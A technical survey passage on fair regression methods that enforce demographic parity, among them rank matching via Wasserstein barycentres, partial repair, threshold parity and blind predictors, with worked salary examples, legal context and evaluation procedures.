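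Their experiments illustrate the trade-off more than they measure it. They simulated 4,000 people 30 times, with a response that was higher and more curved in group B. They then fitted a decision tree and recalibrated its predictions on a grid of 201 values from −100 to 100. Enforcing parity at the three quartiles reduced the group differences there and kept most of the predictions' structure elsewhere. Matching the whole distribution made the groups' predictions overlap almost completely but could distort them substantially. Adding thresholds lowered the KS distance and raised the error. Results on the crime data with boosted trees were similar.

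Fewer constraints add less error by definition, at least in a large sample, so the size of the difference is what matters, and it depends on the data. The simulation also clips all values at 100, although under its formula about 28% of group B has an expected response above that. Error is measured as the distance from the unconstrained predictions, not from the responses, so it can't be used to judge whether the original model was accurate.

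Selected thresholds suit decisions with known, stable cut-offs. Charpentier and colleagues mention lenders, whose regulators compare approval rates, and pay reporting in Britain and the European Union, which covers medians and quartiles. The method poorly suits a score whose users will set their own cut-offs later. A firm could also abuse it by picking thresholds where its model already looks good and leaving a disparity in the tail uncorrected. The paper recommends publishing the chosen thresholds, testing alternatives and checking the tails separately.

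### Choosing the grid size

A finer grid reduces the rounding loss but adds constraints. Chzhen and colleagues bound the loss for a grid with step h by 2σh + h², where σ is the standard deviation of the response, so halving a small step roughly halves the bound. But the analyst then has to estimate more shares from the same people. If the smallest group has 400 people in the second sample, a grid of 21 values leaves about 19 people per value, and a grid of 201 leaves about two.

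The papers balance these effects differently. The table gives the grid sizes their theory suggests for a sample of 10,000, ignoring unknown constants.

| Method | Rule | Grid values |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration, 2020 | 2 × (sample size)^(1/4) + 1 | 21 |
| Selected thresholds, 2026 | (sample size)^(1/3) | 22 |
| Refitting, 2019 | Proportional to the square root | About 100 |
| Recalibration, 2024 | 2 × square root + 1 | 201 |

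Part of the disagreement arises because the proofs bound different quantities. The 2020 bound covers the difference between the groups on any set of grid values, so small errors can add up across the whole grid, which favours a coarse one. In practice the bound seems too pessimistic, since going from 13 grid values to 25 on the crime data lowered both the MSE and the disparity.

Experimenters do not follow the rules closely. For selected thresholds, the bound on the parity violation contains the term K²/N, for K grid values and N people in the second sample. In the simulation, K = 201 and N is at most 4,000, so this term is at least 10. The parity violation is a difference between shares and cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for the simulation, even though the method appeared to work there.

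The position of the grid values can matter as much as their number. In the running example, the seven values 20, 30, …, 80 give a mean squared change of 125, the same as the three values 25, 45 and 65. A grid in steps of 5 lowers it to 112.5, the same as with no grid. An analyst can start with about 20 values, place some at any cut-offs that matter, and double the number until, on held-out data, the MSE stops falling or the KS distance starts to rise.

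## Matching predictions by rank within each group

Under squared loss, the best predictor with demographic parity has an explicit formula, so it needs neither the rounding nor the numerical search for offsets that recalibration on a grid requires. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020) derived the formula in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, and Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020) found it independently in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*. To apply it, the analyst takes a person's rank within their own group, looks up what the model predicts at that rank in every group, and averages those predictions, weighting each group by its share of the population.

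### The formula and why it is optimal

Let Fₛ(t) be the share of group s with a prediction of t or less, and let Qₛ(u) be the prediction at rank u, so that Qₛ(0.5) is the group's median. If group t makes up a share pₜ of the population, a person in group s with features x gets

g(x, s) = Σₜ pₜ · Qₜ(Fₛ(f(x, s)))

The function f is the conditional mean given the features and the group. The theorem assumes that the predictions of f have a density in every group, which rules out ties. The proof has three steps.

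1. Because f is the conditional mean, the MSE of any other predictor g equals the MSE of f plus the mean squared difference between f and g. The task is therefore to find the predictor with parity that is closest to f.
2. Under parity, all groups share one distribution of predictions. Whatever that distribution is, the cheapest way to move a group's predictions into it keeps people in order. Moving 20 and 30 to 25 and 40 costs 25 + 100 = 125 in squared distance if the order stays the same, but 400 + 25 = 425 if the two people swap places.
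3. It remains to choose the common distribution. At each rank u, the analyst needs the number q that minimises Σₛ pₛ (Qₛ(u) − q)², and that number is the weighted average of the groups' predictions. These averages rise with u, so together they form a valid distribution.

The average squared distance in step 2 is the squared transport distance, also called the squared Wasserstein-2 distance:

W₂²(A, B) = average over all ranks u of (Q_A(u) − Q_B(u))²

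The common distribution is the Wasserstein barycentre of the groups' distributions, the one with the smallest weighted average squared distance to them. *Matching Code and Law* (2017) argues that the advantage of optimal transport is that it adjusts the whole distribution of scores, while other methods adjust only parts of it, such as the mean.

Le Gouic and colleagues extend the argument to any criterion that depends only on the groups' prediction distributions. The smallest possible increase in mean squared error is then the smallest weighted average squared distance from the original distributions to a set of distributions that meets the criterion. Mean parity is one such criterion, and meeting it in the running example increases the error by at least 100.

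### The price in the running example

| Rank | Group A | Group B | Both groups afterwards | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20 | 30 | 25 | +5 | −5 |
| Second | 30 | 50 | 40 | +10 | −10 |
| Third | 40 | 60 | 50 | +10 | −10 |
| Highest | 50 | 80 | 65 | +15 | −15 |

The KS distance is now 0, and the mean squared change is (25 + 100 + 100 + 225)/4 = 112.5. Equalising the means accounts for 100 of this. That shift already matches the two middle ranks, and moving the other four predictions by 5 each costs the remaining 12.5. (The grid in the previous section also added 12.5, but that is a coincidence.)

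For two groups there is a shortcut. If the groups have shares p and 1 − p and their predictions at some rank are D apart, people in the first group move by (1 − p)D and people in the second by pD. The weighted average of the squares is p(1 − p)² D² + (1 − p)p² D² = p(1 − p)D², so

price of parity = p(1 − p) × W₂²(A, B)

In the running example, the predictions matched by rank differ by 10, 20, 20 and 30, so the squared transport distance is 450. The two groups are the same size, so the mean squared error increases by a quarter of that, or 112.5. With more groups, the increase is the sum, over all pairs of groups, of the product of their population shares and the squared distance between them. If group A were only 10% of the population, the increase would fall to 40.5, but predictions for its members would move nine times as far as those for everyone else.

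The mean squared change in the predictions equals the rise in MSE only if the original predictions are the true conditional means. Here the MSE against the recorded salaries rises by 142.5, from 52 to 194.5, which is 30 more than the mean squared change. The rise is larger because the predictions in group A go up, and those that were already too high go up by more on average. In group B, predictions come down, and those that were already too low come down by more.

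### The algorithm and its guarantee

In practice the analyst has to estimate the ranks and quantiles. Chzhen and colleagues do it as follows.

1. Fit any regression method to data with recorded responses.
2. Take a second sample from each group, for which no responses are needed, and compute the predictions. Add a tiny random number to each one, say between −0.00001 and 0.00001, to break ties.
3. Split each group's predictions into two halves and sort both.
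4. For a new person, compute the prediction, add the same kind of noise and find its position in the first half for that person's group.
5. Look up the prediction at the same relative position in the second half for every group, and average these with the groups' shares as weights.

Someone who ranks 150th out of 200 in step 4 therefore gets the average of the predictions three quarters of the way up each group's other list. The lists are sorted only once, and each new prediction then takes only a quick search.

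The expected KS distance between two groups is at most 6/√(N + 1), where N is the size of the smaller group's second sample. This holds for any base model and any data, because a new person is equally likely to have any rank among people from the same group. With N = 400, the bound is 0.30, well above the expected distance of about 0.09 under standard large-sample theory. Using the bound to guarantee an expected distance of at most 0.05 would require N to be about 14,400.

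The noise in step 2 is harmless when predictions are continuous. But if a decision tree gives 300 people in one group the same prediction, their order depends only on the noise. If they fill the ranks from 40% to 70%, the algorithm spreads them at random between the 40th and 70th percentiles of the barycentre.

Chzhen and colleagues also show that an accurate base model gives an accurate final one, but this requires the density of the predictions in each group to stay above some positive number. They call that assumption rather strong, and their experiments suggest that the method works without it. (In the same experiments it usually had the lowest KS distance and a higher MSE than its rivals.)

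### Could a method that builds parity into the fit do better?

Fukuchi (2025), in *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing*, answers this for the worst case. The comparison covers every algorithm whose predictions approach parity as the samples grow. Each one has a worst-case error, its largest expected squared distance from the best predictor with parity over a whole class of possible data distributions. The lowest worst-case error that any of them can reach satisfies

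ordinary error ≤ fair error ≤ C × (ordinary error + map error)

The ordinary error is the same quantity for regression without a fairness constraint. The map error comes from estimating the functions that map each group's predictions to the barycentre, and C is a constant. If ordinary regression is harder than estimating these functions, the fair error shrinks at the same rate as the ordinary error. Fitting the best ordinary model and then correcting it is therefore optimal up to a constant factor.

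Ordinary regression usually is harder, because a map has only one input. If the maps have two derivatives, the map error falls roughly like n^(−0.8). For an equally smooth function of four features, the best ordinary regression manages only n^(−0.5). (The paper prints half that exponent, which doesn't affect the conclusion.)

The theorem assumes that the analyst does not know in advance how the groups differ. It also requires each map to have a slope between 1/L and L for some fixed L, and the distribution of predictions to have no gaps. The accuracy result of Chzhen and colleagues requires stronger assumptions and cannot show a rate faster than 1/√n.

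The result gives practitioners a reason to put effort into the base model. It does not show which method will perform best on a particular dataset, since C could be large. Fukuchi proves it for an estimator that finds all the maps jointly under a constraint linking them, not for the sort-and-average estimator, and acknowledges that the joint estimator may be hard to compute.

### What a rank has to mean

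The formula needs each person's group at prediction time. If the law forbids using it, a different predictor is optimal, as the next section explains. As with the shift of the means, people with the same original prediction can get different adjusted predictions because of their group labels. Of the two people with an original prediction of 50, the one in group A had the highest prediction in that group and now gets 65, while the one in group B had the third highest and now gets 40.

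Defenders of this approach reply that the two were never equal. Chzhen and colleagues describe the original prediction as the current market salary, which may be discriminatory. If employers underpay group A, someone from that group whom the market pays 50 is probably a stronger candidate than someone from group B on the same salary, and rank within the group is a better guide to ability than salary is. On this view, two candidates with the same rank in their own groups should get the same salary.

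This reply works only if the groups are equally deserving overall and the bias has not changed anyone's order within a group. Two people at the same rank are then equally deserving, and the method treats them equally. But if group B has more experience, the same rank means different things in the two groups. One answer is to match ranks only among people who are alike in some further respect, such as occupation. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) uses this kind of construction, with a separate barycentre at each value of a further variable.

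Even if both conditions hold, the amounts can be wrong. Suppose group B's salaries are fair and group A is underpaid. The fair salaries at the four ranks are then 30, 50, 60 and 80 for both groups, but the method gives 25, 40, 50 and 65. It closes the gap by raising group A's pay only halfway to the fair level and cutting group B's.

The method also keeps the model's ranking within each group, including its mistakes. In group B, the model ranked someone who earns 50 above someone who earns 60, and after the adjustment the first person's prediction is 50 and the second's is 40. A model trained on few people from a minority is likely to make more such mistakes within that minority. Parity between women and men also doesn't help older women if the model ranks them too low among women.

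### Choosing the weights

The weights need not be the groups' population shares. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, discuss three choices of weights. The table applies them to a minority that makes up 10% of the population, at a rank where the model predicts 40 for the minority and 60 for the majority.

| Weights | New prediction | Change for minority | Change for majority | Change in overall average | Mean squared change |
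|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population shares | 58 | +18 | −2 | 0 | 36 |
| Equal | 50 | +10 | −10 | −8 | 100 |
| Inverse of population shares | 42 | +2 | −18 | −16 | 292 |

Weighting by population share minimises the ordinary MSE and is the only one of these choices that leaves the total payroll unchanged. Equal weights preserve the sum of the groups' average salaries, which Chzhen and Schreuder interpret as a fixed budget, but this keeps the actual payroll fixed only if the groups are the same size. An analyst who believes one group's salaries are fair and the other's are not could put all the weight on the first group.

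### Partial repair

Chzhen and Schreuder also study predictors that remove only part of the disparity. They measure unfairness by the weighted average squared transport distance from the groups' distributions to their barycentre. For the original predictions in the running example, this is 112.5, the same as the price of full parity. They look for the most accurate predictor whose unfairness is at most a share α of the original. The answer is a simple mixture of the original prediction f and the rank-matched prediction g:

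√α · f + (1 − √α) · g

Its price is (1 − √α)² times that of full parity.

| Share α kept | Group A | Group B | Price | Mean gap | KS distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30, 50, 60, 80 | 0 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 1/2 | 21.5, 32.9, 42.9, 54.4 | 28.5, 47.1, 57.1, 75.6 | 9.7 | 14.1 | 0.5 |
| 1/4 | 22.5, 35, 45, 57.5 | 27.5, 45, 55, 72.5 | 28.1 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 25, 40, 50, 65 | 25, 40, 50, 65 | 112.5 | 0 | 0 |

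Halving the unfairness adds less than 9% of the error that full parity adds, which Chzhen and Schreuder present as a strikingly good trade-off. The increase is so small partly because unfairness is a squared quantity. Halving it only reduces the mean gap from 20 to 14.1, and doesn't change the KS distance. Halving the gap itself adds a quarter of the error that full parity adds.

If the predictions have bounded densities, sufficiently low unfairness guarantees a low KS distance. The KS distance is at most a constant times the fourth root of the unfairness, so halving this bound requires cutting the unfairness to a sixteenth. Chzhen and Schreuder defend their measure on the ground that multiplying every prediction by ten increases it but not the KS distance.

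These mixtures form the whole Pareto frontier, so no predictor has both lower error and lower unfairness than any of them. More data does not reduce the error that fairness adds. Any method that meets the target with high probability has an error of at least (1 − √α)² times the original unfairness, and is also subject to the usual limits of estimation.

The mixture never reverses the order of two people in the same group. An older partial repair, in *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), can reverse their order because it moves each data value part of the way towards a median and measures the distance in ranks instead of amounts.

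Wang and colleagues instead cap the transport distance between each pair of groups, so the tolerance is in the same units as the predictions. For two groups under squared loss, the solution adjusts the gap between the groups at each rank, and the type of distance determines how. In the running example, the original gaps are 10, 20, 20 and 30, and the table shows the effect of a cap of 10.

| What the cap limits | How the gaps change | New gaps | Price |
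|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap (Wasserstein-1) | All fall by the same amount, but not below 0 | 0, 10, 10, 20 | 25 |
| Root mean square gap (Wasserstein-2) | All fall by the same percentage | 4.7, 9.4, 9.4, 14.1 | 31.4 |
| Largest gap (Wasserstein-∞) | Those above the cap fall to the cap | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 37.5 |

The first row increases prediction error the least but leaves the largest gap between the groups at the top. The second row again uses Chzhen and Schreuder's partial repair, with α = 0.22. The third suits an employer who must promise that nobody's prediction is more than 10,000 away from their counterpart's in the other group.

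### Parity only above a threshold

Sometimes only high predictions matter. A hospital may monitor patients above a critical risk level, and a housing office may serve only the applicants at the top of its list. Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, require the groups' distributions to match at and above a threshold z and leave the rest free. The same share b of every group must fall at or below z, and the optimal rule depends on a person's rank within the group:

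- up to rank b, the smaller of z and the person's original prediction
- above rank b, the larger of z and the weighted average of all groups' predictions at that rank

If the second rule gives exactly z, the algorithm adds a tiny amount so that the person counts as above the threshold. The analyst can fix b in advance, for example when there are places for a quarter of each group, or search for the b with the lowest loss.

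In the running example with a threshold of 55, the best b is 75%.

- group A: 20, 30, 40, 65
- group B: 30, 50, 55, 65

This adds 59.4 to the error, about half as much as full parity adds. With b fixed at 50%, it would add 87.5. The KS distance is still 0.5 because of the difference at 40, but the distributions are identical from 55 upwards. An employer can therefore raise the cut-off from 55 to 62 without losing parity. Equal shares at the single threshold of 55 would not ensure this.

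Like parity at chosen thresholds, the rule distorts predictions near the cut-off. In simulated data, one group's predictions had a gap just below the threshold, and the other's clustered just above it. Le Nhat and colleagues also warn that a badly chosen threshold or share can lead to unintended allocations or hide deeper inequities.

As with full rank matching, the parity guarantee holds for any base model. The expected violation above the threshold is at most a constant divided by the square root of the smallest group's expected size in the second sample. Le Nhat and colleagues tested the method with random forests on law students' grades, American crime rates and house prices in 20,640 Californian districts, grouped into north and south. They repeated each experiment 20 times. Lowering the threshold reduced the KS distance and raised the MSE, moving both from the unconstrained model's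 values towards those of full rank matching.

### Losses other than squared error

Averaging across groups is optimal because an average minimises squared distances. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* keeps the ranks but sets the common prediction at each rank to the number with the lowest expected loss over the people at that rank in all groups.

| Loss | Common prediction at each rank |
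|---|---|
| Squared error | Weighted average of the groups' predictions |
| Cross-entropy, for yes-or-no responses | Weighted average of the groups' probabilities |
| Poisson, for counts | Weighted average of the groups' expected counts |
| Absolute error | Median of the groups' pooled responses |

The Poisson row matters to insurers, whose models often predict the logarithm of the expected number of claims. If two groups of equal size have expected counts of 0.1 and 0.3 at the same rank, the common prediction is 0.2. Averaging the logarithms and converting back would give 0.17, which would underestimate total claims.

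Using absolute error instead of squared error changes how far each group's predictions move. Suppose that at some rank a minority of 20% has a median 20 above the majority's, and responses vary around the medians with a standard deviation of 2. Squared error would raise the majority's prediction by 4 and lower the minority's by 16. Absolute error would move both predictions to the pooled median, which is only 0.6 above the majority's own, so the minority's prediction would fall by 19.4.

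For most losses, the analyst cannot look up the common prediction without knowing the distribution of the noise. The paper therefore estimates it from the recorded responses:

1. Fit a separate model for each group and convert every prediction to a rank within the group.
2. Pool the groups and fit a single increasing function from rank to response, using the chosen loss.

The result has parity because everyone at the same rank gets the same prediction. In the running example with squared error, step 2 averages the two recorded salaries at each rank and gives 21, 44, 46 and 69. The MSE is 178.5, compared with 194.5 for averaging the predictions. Some of this improvement comes from fitting and testing on the same eight people. Sharing one function across groups is also an advantage, because a small group does not need enough people for its own quantile curve.

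The optimality proof assumes that the response depends on the features and the group only through the original prediction. This assumption implies sufficiency, which the running example violates. When sufficiency fails, the method still gives parity but may not be the most accurate way to get it.

The experiments cover three of these losses. The first experiment predicted quantiles of the crime rate in American communities, divided into four groups by predominant race. It used the pinball loss, which for the 75th percentile penalizes underprediction three times as heavily as overprediction. Over 100 random splits, the method kept the KS distance low and had a lower loss than an earlier approach that searches for the parity predictor closest to the ordinary quantile model in squared distance.

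The second experiment predicted how many daily activities 12,766 older Americans needed help with, using marital status as the attribute. Ordinary Poisson regression was the only competitor, so the result shows that the method works for counts but doesn't show how it compares with other fair methods. The third experiment used simulated data with outliers and the Huber loss, which limits the influence of large errors. The method reduced disparity when the built-in group difference was 1 and when it was 5, but lost more accuracy at 5.

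## When the protected attribute cannot be used at prediction time

Rank matching needs each person's group, which the analyst may not know or may not be allowed to use. A firm might have the attribute for past customers who answered a survey but not for the next applicant, or the law might forbid the firm to use it in pricing or selection. In both cases the attribute can still be available for training. Researchers call a predictor "aware" if it takes the attribute as an input and "unaware", or blind, if it does not.

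### Two legal limits

A 2004 EU directive requires insurers to charge women and men the same. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU* summary, it originally let member states allow exceptions where accurate data showed sex to be a determining factor. The European Commission noted that every member state let life insurers use sex before the Court of Justice struck down that exemption in its Test-Achats ruling of March 2011. Guidelines from the European Commission (2011) apply the rule to premiums and benefits in new contracts from 21 December 2012, "without any possible exception", so even a real statistical difference in risk no longer justifies a different premium.

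In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by characteristics such as race and sex. On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule, effective from 21 July, that changes the regulation implementing the act (Congress.wiki, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026). According to a summary by the law firm Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the rule effectively ends liability under the act for disparate impact, where a neutral practice affects groups unequally, and stops for-profit lenders from using certain protected characteristics to define special purpose credit programmes. Those programmes had let lenders openly favour a disadvantaged group. Lenders still may not use race or sex in a credit model, but they are under less federal pressure to equalise the results.

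This could change again. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* reports a federal lawsuit to vacate the rule. It is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and the rule does not change state laws, as LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes.

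### Where each method needs the attribute

| Attribute needed | Methods |
|---|---|
| For every prediction | Shifting the group means; rank matching; grid recalibration with offsets for each group; linear models that remove the attribute's effect from the features; a separate model for each group |
| In training, and optional as a feature | Error caps; constraints on group means in regressions and trees; pairwise, kernel and maximal-correlation penalties; reweighting for separation; refitting on a grid |
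| In training, then either the true group or an estimate | Post-processing with group probabilities |

Parity above a threshold belongs in the top row because Le Nhat and colleagues assume that the attribute is available at prediction time. Methods in the other two rows can run with or without it. Berk and colleagues found little benefit from fitting separate models for each group, but using the attribute can help a lot with demographic parity.

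### A lower bound on the error

Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, proves a limit on how accurate a blind predictor with demographic parity can be. For two groups and any k ≥ 1,

error in group A + error in group B ≥ Wₖ(Y_A, Y_B)

The error in group a is (E[|f(X) − Y|ᵏ | A = a])^(1/k), which is the mean absolute error for k = 1 and the root mean squared error for k = 2. Wₖ is the transport distance of order k between the groups' response distributions.

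The proof uses the triangle inequality. The distance between group A's responses and group B's responses is at most the sum of three distances: between group A's responses and its predictions, between the two groups' predictions, and between group B's predictions and its responses. Under parity, the second distance is 0. The first and third are each at most the corresponding group's error, because moving every response to the same person's prediction is one way to turn the group's responses into its predictions, though another way may require less movement.

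In the running example, the recorded salaries, sorted, are 22, 28, 42, 48 in group A and 20, 50, 60, 90 in group B. The differences between the groups at each rank are 2, 22, 18 and 42, so W₁ is 21 and W₂ is 25.4. Under parity, the groups' mean absolute errors therefore add up to at least 21, and their root mean squared errors to at least 25.4. The original model's errors add up to 12 on either measure. Rank matching gets fairly close to the lower bounds, with sums of 22.5 and 27.4.

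The overall error can be low even when the error in a small group is large. If a group's population share is p, the bound implies that the overall MSE is at least p(1 − p) × W₂². This minimum is 161 when the groups are the same size and 58 when group A is 10% of the population. An overall MSE of 58 would require a root mean squared error of 22.8 in the minority and 2.5 in the majority. Zhao therefore recommends judging models by the unweighted average of the two groups' errors.

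The proof of the bound does not assume that the predictor is blind, and Zhao notes when illustrating the proof that the two groups may have different predictors. The bound is valid for blind models, but it cannot be used to measure how much error blindness adds.

Zhao's version of the bound for noisy responses and approximate parity is a lower bound on the added error, but it subtracts twice the error that no predictor could avoid. If the original model in the running example is the best available, the bound is 21.2 − 2 × (2 + 10) = −2.8, which rules nothing out.

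Zhao also trained blind neural networks on law students' data, with a penalty on the transport distance between the groups' internal features. Over five runs, the strongest penalty reduced the average KS distance from 0.30 to 0.05, while the overall error went from 0.034 to 0.035. The KS distance varied by about 0.06 between runs, so an analyst could not rely on a single fit.

### The best blind predictor

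Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, characterise the most accurate blind predictor with parity for two groups under squared error. It depends on only two numbers for each person. One is the ordinary prediction h(x) = E[Y | X = x], and the other is a score for how typical the features are of each group:

Δ(x) = P(group 1 | x) / p₁ − P(group 2 | x) / p₂

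where p₁ and p₂ are the groups' population shares. Features with a score of 0 are equally common in both groups. Whatever prediction they receive affects both distributions equally, so these people keep their ordinary predictions. The method pairs people with positive scores with people with negative ones, and each pair gets a common prediction. Within a pair, the distance each prediction moves is proportional to the size of the score.

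Suppose the groups are equally large. One set of features has an ordinary prediction of 30 and a 75% probability of belonging to group 1, so its score is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Another has an ordinary prediction of 56 and a 90% probability of belonging to group 2, so its score is 0.2 − 1.8 = −1.6. If the method pairs them, the first prediction rises by 10 and the second falls by 16, so both become 40.

The best pairing minimises the total of (h₁ − h₂)² / (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂|). This is again an optimal transport problem, but each person now has two coordinates instead of one, so sorting no longer solves it. The solution has no explicit formula, unlike the rank matching that is optimal when the attribute is available.

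The running example can be solved by hand if we assume that the original prediction is the only feature and equals the true conditional mean in both groups. Predictions of 30 and 50 occur once in each group and do not change. Predictions of 20 and 40 occur only in group A, and 60 and 80 only in group B. The best pairs are 20 with 60 and 40 with 80.

- group A: 40, 30, 60, 50
- group B: 30, 50, 40, 60

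The KS distance is 0, but the mean squared change is 200, compared with 112.5 for rank matching. The person in group A who started at 20 also now ranks above the one who started at 30.

These figures contradict Zhao's claim that, in the noiseless case, parity reduces an aware predictor's accuracy more than a blind one's. Zhao reasons that the aware predictor starts out more accurate and that both have the same options once parity applies, but their options differ. If every salary here equalled its original prediction, both predictors would start with no error, and parity would raise the error to 200 for the blind one and 112.5 for the aware one.

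Divol and Gaucher prove that some loss of order is unavoidable if the ordinary predictor violates parity and all features can occur in both groups. Suppose a fair predictor always gave a higher number to whoever had the higher ordinary prediction in the same group. Each fair number would then correspond to one ordinary prediction, and the correspondence would be the same in both groups because the same features occur in both. But the fair numbers have the same distribution in both groups, so the ordinary predictions would too, which contradicts the assumption. (Ties count as a loss of order, so a constant prediction is no exception.)

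For a yes-or-no response, the best blind rule with equal acceptance rates accepts people for whom h(x) ≥ y + κΔ(x), where y is the cut-off and κ is the number that equalises the rates. Such rules can reject someone at a low cut-off and accept the same person at a higher one, which never happens with an aware predictor. When it does happen, no single score gives the best rule at every cut-off, and an employer with one fixed cut-off may do better to fit a rule for it directly.

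### Post-processing with estimated groups

The 2024 grid method of Chzhen and colleagues works without the attribute at prediction time. For two groups, it amounts to replacing the group label in the offsets with the score Δ(x).

1. On data with responses and attributes, fit a regression for h(x) and a classifier for the group probabilities.
2. Take a second sample with features only. It needs neither responses nor group labels.
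3. Charge each person (h(x) − q)² − λ(q)Δ(x) for each grid value q, and adjust the numbers λ(q), one person at a time, until the estimated group shares match at every q.
4. For a new person, draw a grid value at random, with probabilities that strongly favour the lowest charge.

The quality of the classifier matters most for small groups, because the bound on the parity violation depends on the classifier's errors divided by each group's share of the population. A typical error of 5 percentage points in the group probability adds about 0.14 to the bound if the groups are equal in size, but 0.50 if one of them is 10% of the population, which makes the bound too loose to guarantee much.

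Chzhen and colleagues tested the method on crime rates and law students' grades, using linear regression for the predictions and logistic regression for the group probabilities. They compared it with the refitting method of Agarwal and colleagues at five tolerances, with ten runs each. The method did about as well as refitting or better, even when refitting could use the second sample with its responses. Refitting took 13.5 hours to run.

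Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, solve the pairing problem directly. Their FAUST algorithm finds the best pairs in a sample and computes everyone's new prediction. It then trains a regression to reproduce these predictions from h(x) and Δ(x), so it needs no grid or random draw. An analyst who has an imperfect indicator of the group, and may use it, can add it as another feature.

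FAUST can also remove only part of the disparity. With a Wasserstein penalty, every paired prediction moves part of the way toward its counterpart. In the running example, a penalty weight of ¼ moves predictions of 20 and 60 to 30 and 50. A total variation penalty ignores distances and counts only predictions without a match in the other group, so a pair either merges completely or does not move. The Wasserstein penalty gave better trade-offs in the experiments, even when total variation was the measure of unfairness.

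Over ten random splits of the law school and crime data, FAUST matched or beat the method of Chzhen and colleagues and ran up to 28 times faster. With the Wasserstein penalty, its results came close to those of its aware version. But it handles only two groups and has no finite-sample guarantee yet.

Generali Lince and colleagues found that guessing each person's group and applying rank matching to the guesses generally fails to achieve parity. Rank matching equalises the guessed groups, but the real groups can still differ because members of one real group may rank lower within each guessed group. In their simulated data, most of the original gap remained.

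### Inferring the group from other features

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, object that a blind method still treats groups differently, and does so badly. They simulated 2,000 job candidates whom an employer had judged only on experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. The data also included hair length. A blind method nearly equalised men's and women's hiring rates by rewarding long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years' experience whom the employer would have hired, and favoured long-haired men.

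Lipton and colleagues found the same pattern in real applications to a master's programme, after changing a quarter of women's admissions to rejections to simulate bias. The features predicted gender only slightly better than chance. Even so, the blind method turned 43 admissions into rejections, five of them for women. Separate thresholds for women and men made the admission rates almost equal, with accuracy less than 1% below the blind method's. They also prove that, at the same acceptance rates, a blind rule is never more accurate than the best aware one.

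*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds a concern about incentives. A blind method may favour applicants from sub-fields with more women, such as human-computer interaction, over those from machine learning, which puts women who enter male-dominated fields at a disadvantage. Firms also have a reason to collect more features that reveal group membership, since these make parity easier to achieve.

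All these examples concern yes-or-no decisions, but Divol and Gaucher reach the same conclusion for regression. Features can affect a prediction through the score Δ(x) because they indicate the group, even if they are unrelated to the response.

The practical reply is that using the protected attribute at prediction time may be illegal or impossible. An uncorrected blind model also infers group membership implicitly, because it averages over the groups a person might belong to, as Lindholm and colleagues showed. A deterministic blind predictor also gives two people with the same features the same prediction, whereas rank matching can give them different predictions if they belong to different groups.

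The legal part of this reply is doubtful. Lipton and colleagues note that American employment law also counts intentional discrimination through proxies as disparate treatment. A score for someone's probable sex, computed to shift their prediction, looks a lot like a proxy. A method may therefore be unlawful even if the attribute is missing from its inputs.

An analyst can at least drop features that have no bearing on the response, such as hair length, so that the model cannot raise predictions because of them. Enforcing parity may then reduce accuracy more. Dropping these features does not restore the order within groups. In the running example, the only feature was the salary prediction itself, and the person who started at 20 still overtook the one who started at 30.

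## Checking and comparing the fitted models

Most of the guarantees in the previous sections hold on the training data or in large samples, so an analyst has to measure error and disparity again on people whose data were not used to fit the model.

### A procedure for judging a model

1. Before fitting anything, set aside a test set with the same share of each group as the full data.
2. Divide the remaining people into one part for fitting, one for any recalibration and one, the validation set, for choosing settings such as the penalty weight.
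3. Fit the model at a range of settings, from no fairness term to the strictest one.
4. Choose among the settings on the validation set, and use the test set only once, at the end.
5. Report the number of people, the MSE and the average residual for each group, then the overall MSE, the chosen measure of disparity and the KS distance.
6. Put an interval around each error figure by bootstrapping. Draw people from each group's test cases with replacement, recompute the figure, repeat this 1,000 times and report the middle 95% of the results.
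7. Repeat everything with new random splits.

The last step matters because results from a single split can mislead. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), Friedler and colleagues compared fairness methods on several datasets in 2019 and found that the results were sensitive to how the data were split into training and test sets.

Here is step 5 for the running example, with all eight people as the test set.

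| Model | MSE, group A | MSE, group B | Overall MSE | Average residual, A and B | Mean gap | KS distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 100 | 52 | 0, 0 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Partial repair, α = ¼ | 37 | 153 | 95 | +5, −5 | 10 | 0.25 |
| Means shifted | 104 | 200 | 152 | +10, −10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Recalibration on three values | 149 | 225 | 187 | +10, −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Rank matching | 126.5 | 262.5 | 194.5 | +10, −10 | 0 | 0 |
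| Best blind predictor | 164 | 300 | 232 | +10, −10 | 0 | 0 |

The overall MSE alone would hide that every correction leaves group B with the larger error. (Recalibration beats rank matching here only because the original predictions are not the true conditional means.)

Intervals are wide for small groups. If the errors are roughly normal, the standard error of a group's MSE is √(2/n) times the MSE. The 95% interval is then about ±16% with 300 people and ±51% with 30. To compare two models, the analyst should subtract their squared errors person by person and compute an interval for the average difference. This is usually more precise than comparing two separate intervals, because the models share much of their error.

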